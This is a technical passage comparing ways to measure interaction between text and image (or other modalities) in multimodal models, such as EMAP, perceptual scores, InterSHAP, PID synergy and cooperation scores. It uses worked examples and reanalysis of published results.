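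The separate classifier is the only method whose output changes when the bits become correlated. It learns what the text reveals about the label, including through the text's association with the image. The other methods test how the existing model reacts to a changed input. The separate classifier never processes an unnatural pair, but it doesn't measure how the multimodal model uses the text.

EMAP and the perceptual score of Gat and colleagues use the same mismatched pairs, but EMAP averages the model's scores before choosing an answer, while the perceptual score shuffles the images, takes the model's answer for each random image, and then averages the accuracy. Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes" for 80% of images, and a perfect model outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Under EMAP, the average output is 0.8, so the answer is always "yes", which is right 80% of the time. With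 shuffled images, the model's answer is "yes" 80% of the time regardless of the real image, so it is right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Shuffling can therefore lower a model's accuracy below that of always giving the most common answer.

In the sentiment dataset CMU-MOSEI, 71.04% of clips are positive. From the scores Hu and colleagues published, one can calculate that their early fusion model is 71.0% accurate when zeros replace the transcript, the same as always answering "positive". With transcripts from random clips, its accuracy falls to 62.8%. The transcript therefore seems almost twice as important to the same model when it is shuffled as when it is replaced with zeros.

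Zeros have a different problem, because the model may treat them as real input values. In the skunk example, an image bit of 0 means that there is no skunk. In the fourth case of the table, a model that computes AND gets a cooperation score of +50, because a single 0 makes it answer "no". A model that computes OR is also right on every real pair, but it needs only one 1 to answer "yes", so its score is 100 − 100 − 100 + 50 = −50. The scores differ only because 0 was used as the replacement. Replacing the missing bit with 1 would reverse the signs.

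Replacing the image with noise avoids giving the model a specific wrong picture, but the model may still guess confidently. In Xiu and colleagues' experiments on large vision-language models, such guesses counted as information from the text.

### When text and image are strongly correlated

Mismatched pairs are harmless when any text could plausibly appear with any image. But when text and image are strongly correlated, most mismatched pairs are unlike anything in the training data, and the model's outputs on them can determine the result.

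For example, suppose text and image always agree and the label is their shared bit. A model gives these scores, where a score above zero means "yes":

| | Image 0 | Image 1 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 0 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Text 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Column average | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Only the pairs on the diagonal occur, and the model gets both right. EMAP gives the first pair a score of 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which changes the answer from "no" to "yes". The other pair gets 2 + 2 − 1.5 = 2.5, and its answer stays correct. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, as it does for XOR.

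But the task doesn't require any interaction, and the data contain no synergy. Either bit is enough on its own, and a text part of −1 or 1 with no image part would reproduce both real scores exactly. The loss comes entirely from the two scores of 3, which the model gives to pairs that never occur in the data, so training didn't correct them. Hessel and Lee are right that this model's function is non-additive, but the result shows little about how the model handles real examples.

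Unnatural pairs can also hide an interaction. Suppose a dataset covers ten equally common topics and each text appears only with images on its own topic. The model's score has two parts. The first is +1 or −1, depending on the text alone. When the topics match, the second is +1 if a detail in the text matches a detail in the image and −1 if it doesn't. When the topics differ, the second part is 0.

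If the details are independent and match half the time, the comparison accounts for half of the variance on real pairs. Across all pairings, only one pair in ten shares a topic, so the variance is 0.1 for the comparison and 1 for the text part. Interaction's share of the variance is then 0.1/1.1, or 9%. Calculating the share separately within each topic would return it to 50%.

The accuracy test doesn't have this problem here. The comparison averages to zero along every row and column, so EMAP removes all of it from the scores of the real pairs. Diluting the interaction lowers its share of the variance but doesn't prevent its removal from changing the model's answers.

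### Several measures on the same networks

Wenderoth and colleagues compared InterSHAP with three other measures on their artificial XOR data. For the networks they trained, the results were:

| Where the information is | InterSHAP | PID synergy | F1 points lost under EMAP | Cooperation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one modality | 0.2% | 0.01 | 0 | 16.5 |
| Split between both | 98.0% | 0.39 | 43.5 | 27.6 |
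| Repeated in both | 38.6% | 0.14 | 1.8 | −47.1 |
| Nowhere (random labels) | 57.8% | 0.48 | 0.6 | 15.1 |

All four measures rank the dataset whose information is split between modalities above the datasets whose information is in one modality or repeated in both. They disagree most about random labels, where InterSHAP counts the network's useless interactions, which barely affect the accuracy that EMAP measures. These two results are compatible and correspond to the first two meanings of "uses interaction".

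PID's results are harder to explain, because it gives random labels more synergy than the dataset designed to contain only synergy. Wenderoth and colleagues say that PID agrees with InterSHAP here, since both give a higher value for random labels than for repeated information. They do not discuss why random labels also score above the synergy dataset. If they decomposed the network's predictions, some of the synergy may be real, since the network can combine the inputs even when the labels are noise. But the estimate is also too low for the exact XOR function, where they report a synergy of 0.39, although the XOR of two fair bits has 1 bit of synergy. The estimator probably lost information when it summarised the roughly 100 features of each modality.

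The cooperation score also differs from the others in two places. For information in one modality, it is 1.6 for the exact function but 16.5 for the network. Wenderoth and colleagues attribute such differences to how the score masks inputs and calculates its baseline. A network that was never trained on zeros in the irrelevant modality may well make more mistakes when given them.

They give the same explanation for the −47.1 on repeated information, but here the score is close to what the formula should give. If either input alone is enough for a correct answer and guessing is right 50% of the time, the score is 100 − 100 − 100 + 50 = −50.

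InterSHAP's interaction for that network is positive, and the difference may come from turning probabilities into answers. The predicted answer has an average probability of about 0.77 with only one of the inputs and 0.53 with only the other. Both are above 0.5, so if most examples are near these averages, either input alone gives the right answer. The same outputs would then show a positive interaction in probability and a negative one in accuracy.

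### Agreement about models, disagreement about tasks

On the medical datasets, the measures mostly agree about which model has more interaction. For cell types, InterSHAP and the cooperation score both fall from early to intermediate to late fusion. PID gives 0.08 for early and intermediate fusion and 0.06 for late fusion. EMAP shows no loss for any of the three. Wenderoth and colleagues explain this by noting that the cell types that rely most on interactions are rare, so they have little influence on overall performance.

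They also write that PID finds much more synergy than InterSHAP, but PID's synergy of 0.08 and InterSHAP's share of 1.9% are in different units. If the PID value is in bits, it is about 6% of the 1.33 bits of entropy in the cell types. That is still higher than InterSHAP's share, though both are small.

The results for intensive-care patients are:

| Task and model | InterSHAP | PID synergy | Points lost under EMAP | Cooperation score |
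|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, baseline | 1.2% | 0.06 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Diagnosis, MVAE | 6.8% | 0.09 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Mortality, baseline | 11.0% | 0.10 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Mortality, MVAE | 12.3% | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

On both tasks, every measure gives MVAE a higher value than the baseline. (The paper's caption for these results states the reverse, but its text matches the numbers.) The measures differ on which task involves more interaction. InterSHAP and PID are higher for predicting mortality, while EMAP shows a slightly larger benefit from interaction for predicting the diagnosis. For the mortality baseline, interaction makes up 11% of the output, yet removing it raises the score by 0.8 points.

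Hu and colleagues allow another comparison, because they report Shapley values and shuffling losses for the same models. They say that the two measure the same contribution when there are only two modalities, but this isn't quite true. For XOR, each input's Shapley value is 25 points and its shuffling loss is 50, because the Shapley value includes only half of the interaction. Adding half the cooperation score to the Shapley value gives the loss from replacing the input with zeros, which one can compare directly with the loss from shuffling. As percentages of each model's accuracy, these losses are:

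| Design | SNLI, first sentence: zeros | SNLI, first sentence: shuffled | CMU-MOSEI, audio: zeros | CMU-MOSEI, audio: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 42.6 | 42.9 | −0.02 | 1.21 |
| Late fusion | 11.7 | 7.0 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Dense fusion | 51.0 | 47.7 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Dynamic dense fusion | 51.6 | 48.4 | −0.42 | 2.41 |

Both methods rank the four designs in the same order on SNLI but in reverse order on CMU-MOSEI. Swapping the audio only within classes, or only across them, gives another order, with late fusion first. The audio effects are all small, so none of the audio rankings means much. When a model clearly relies on an input, the choice of replacement changes the size of the measured effect but not the order of the designs.

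Hessel and Lee suggest applying EMAP to sentence pairs like these, which would settle whether the late-fusion model's cooperation score on SNLI reflects a real interaction.

Liang and colleagues compared their decomposition with other information measures, including whole-minus-sum (WMS). WMS is the three-way information with its sign reversed, so it also mixes synergy with redundancy. For AND, it gives 0.5 − 0.31 = 0.19 bits. Liang and colleagues treat Shapley values as a tool for a different question, because they describe a trained model rather than the data.

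### Choosing a measure

Like InterSHAP, the EMAP projection needs no labels and works on single examples, and Hessel and Lee applied it to individual tweets. Wenderoth and colleagues nevertheless present these two properties as InterSHAP's improvements on EMAP. InterSHAP takes less compute than EMAP only when it uses a fixed stand-in or a small sample of replacements.

The table below gives the cost for 500 examples with one text and one image each:

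| Measure | Question it answers | Access and data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost under EMAP | Do interactions make this model more accurate? | Scores for mismatched pairs, correct labels | 250,000 scores |
| Residual share of variance | How much of the output is non-additive? | Scores for mismatched pairs | 250,000 scores |
| Perceptual score | How much does accuracy depend on having the right image or text? | Answers to mismatched pairs, correct labels | 3,000 answers per modality, with five replacements each |
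| InterSHAP | What share of the average effect on the output is interaction? | Scores with inputs replaced | 2,000 scores with one fixed stand-in per modality |
| Cooperation score | How far does accuracy with both inputs differ from what the separate accuracies predict? | Answers with inputs replaced, correct labels | 1,500 answers |
| PID with CVX | How much information about the label comes only from both inputs together? | Grouped inputs, with correct labels or a model's predictions | One optimisation, plus 500 answers if it uses predictions |
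| PID with BATCH | The same, for continuous features | Features, with correct labels or predictions | Training three classifiers and a network that re-pairs the inputs |
| PID for a large vision-language model | How much information about its own answers comes only from both inputs together? | Internal embeddings and option probabilities | 1,500 model runs, plus training the re-pairing network |
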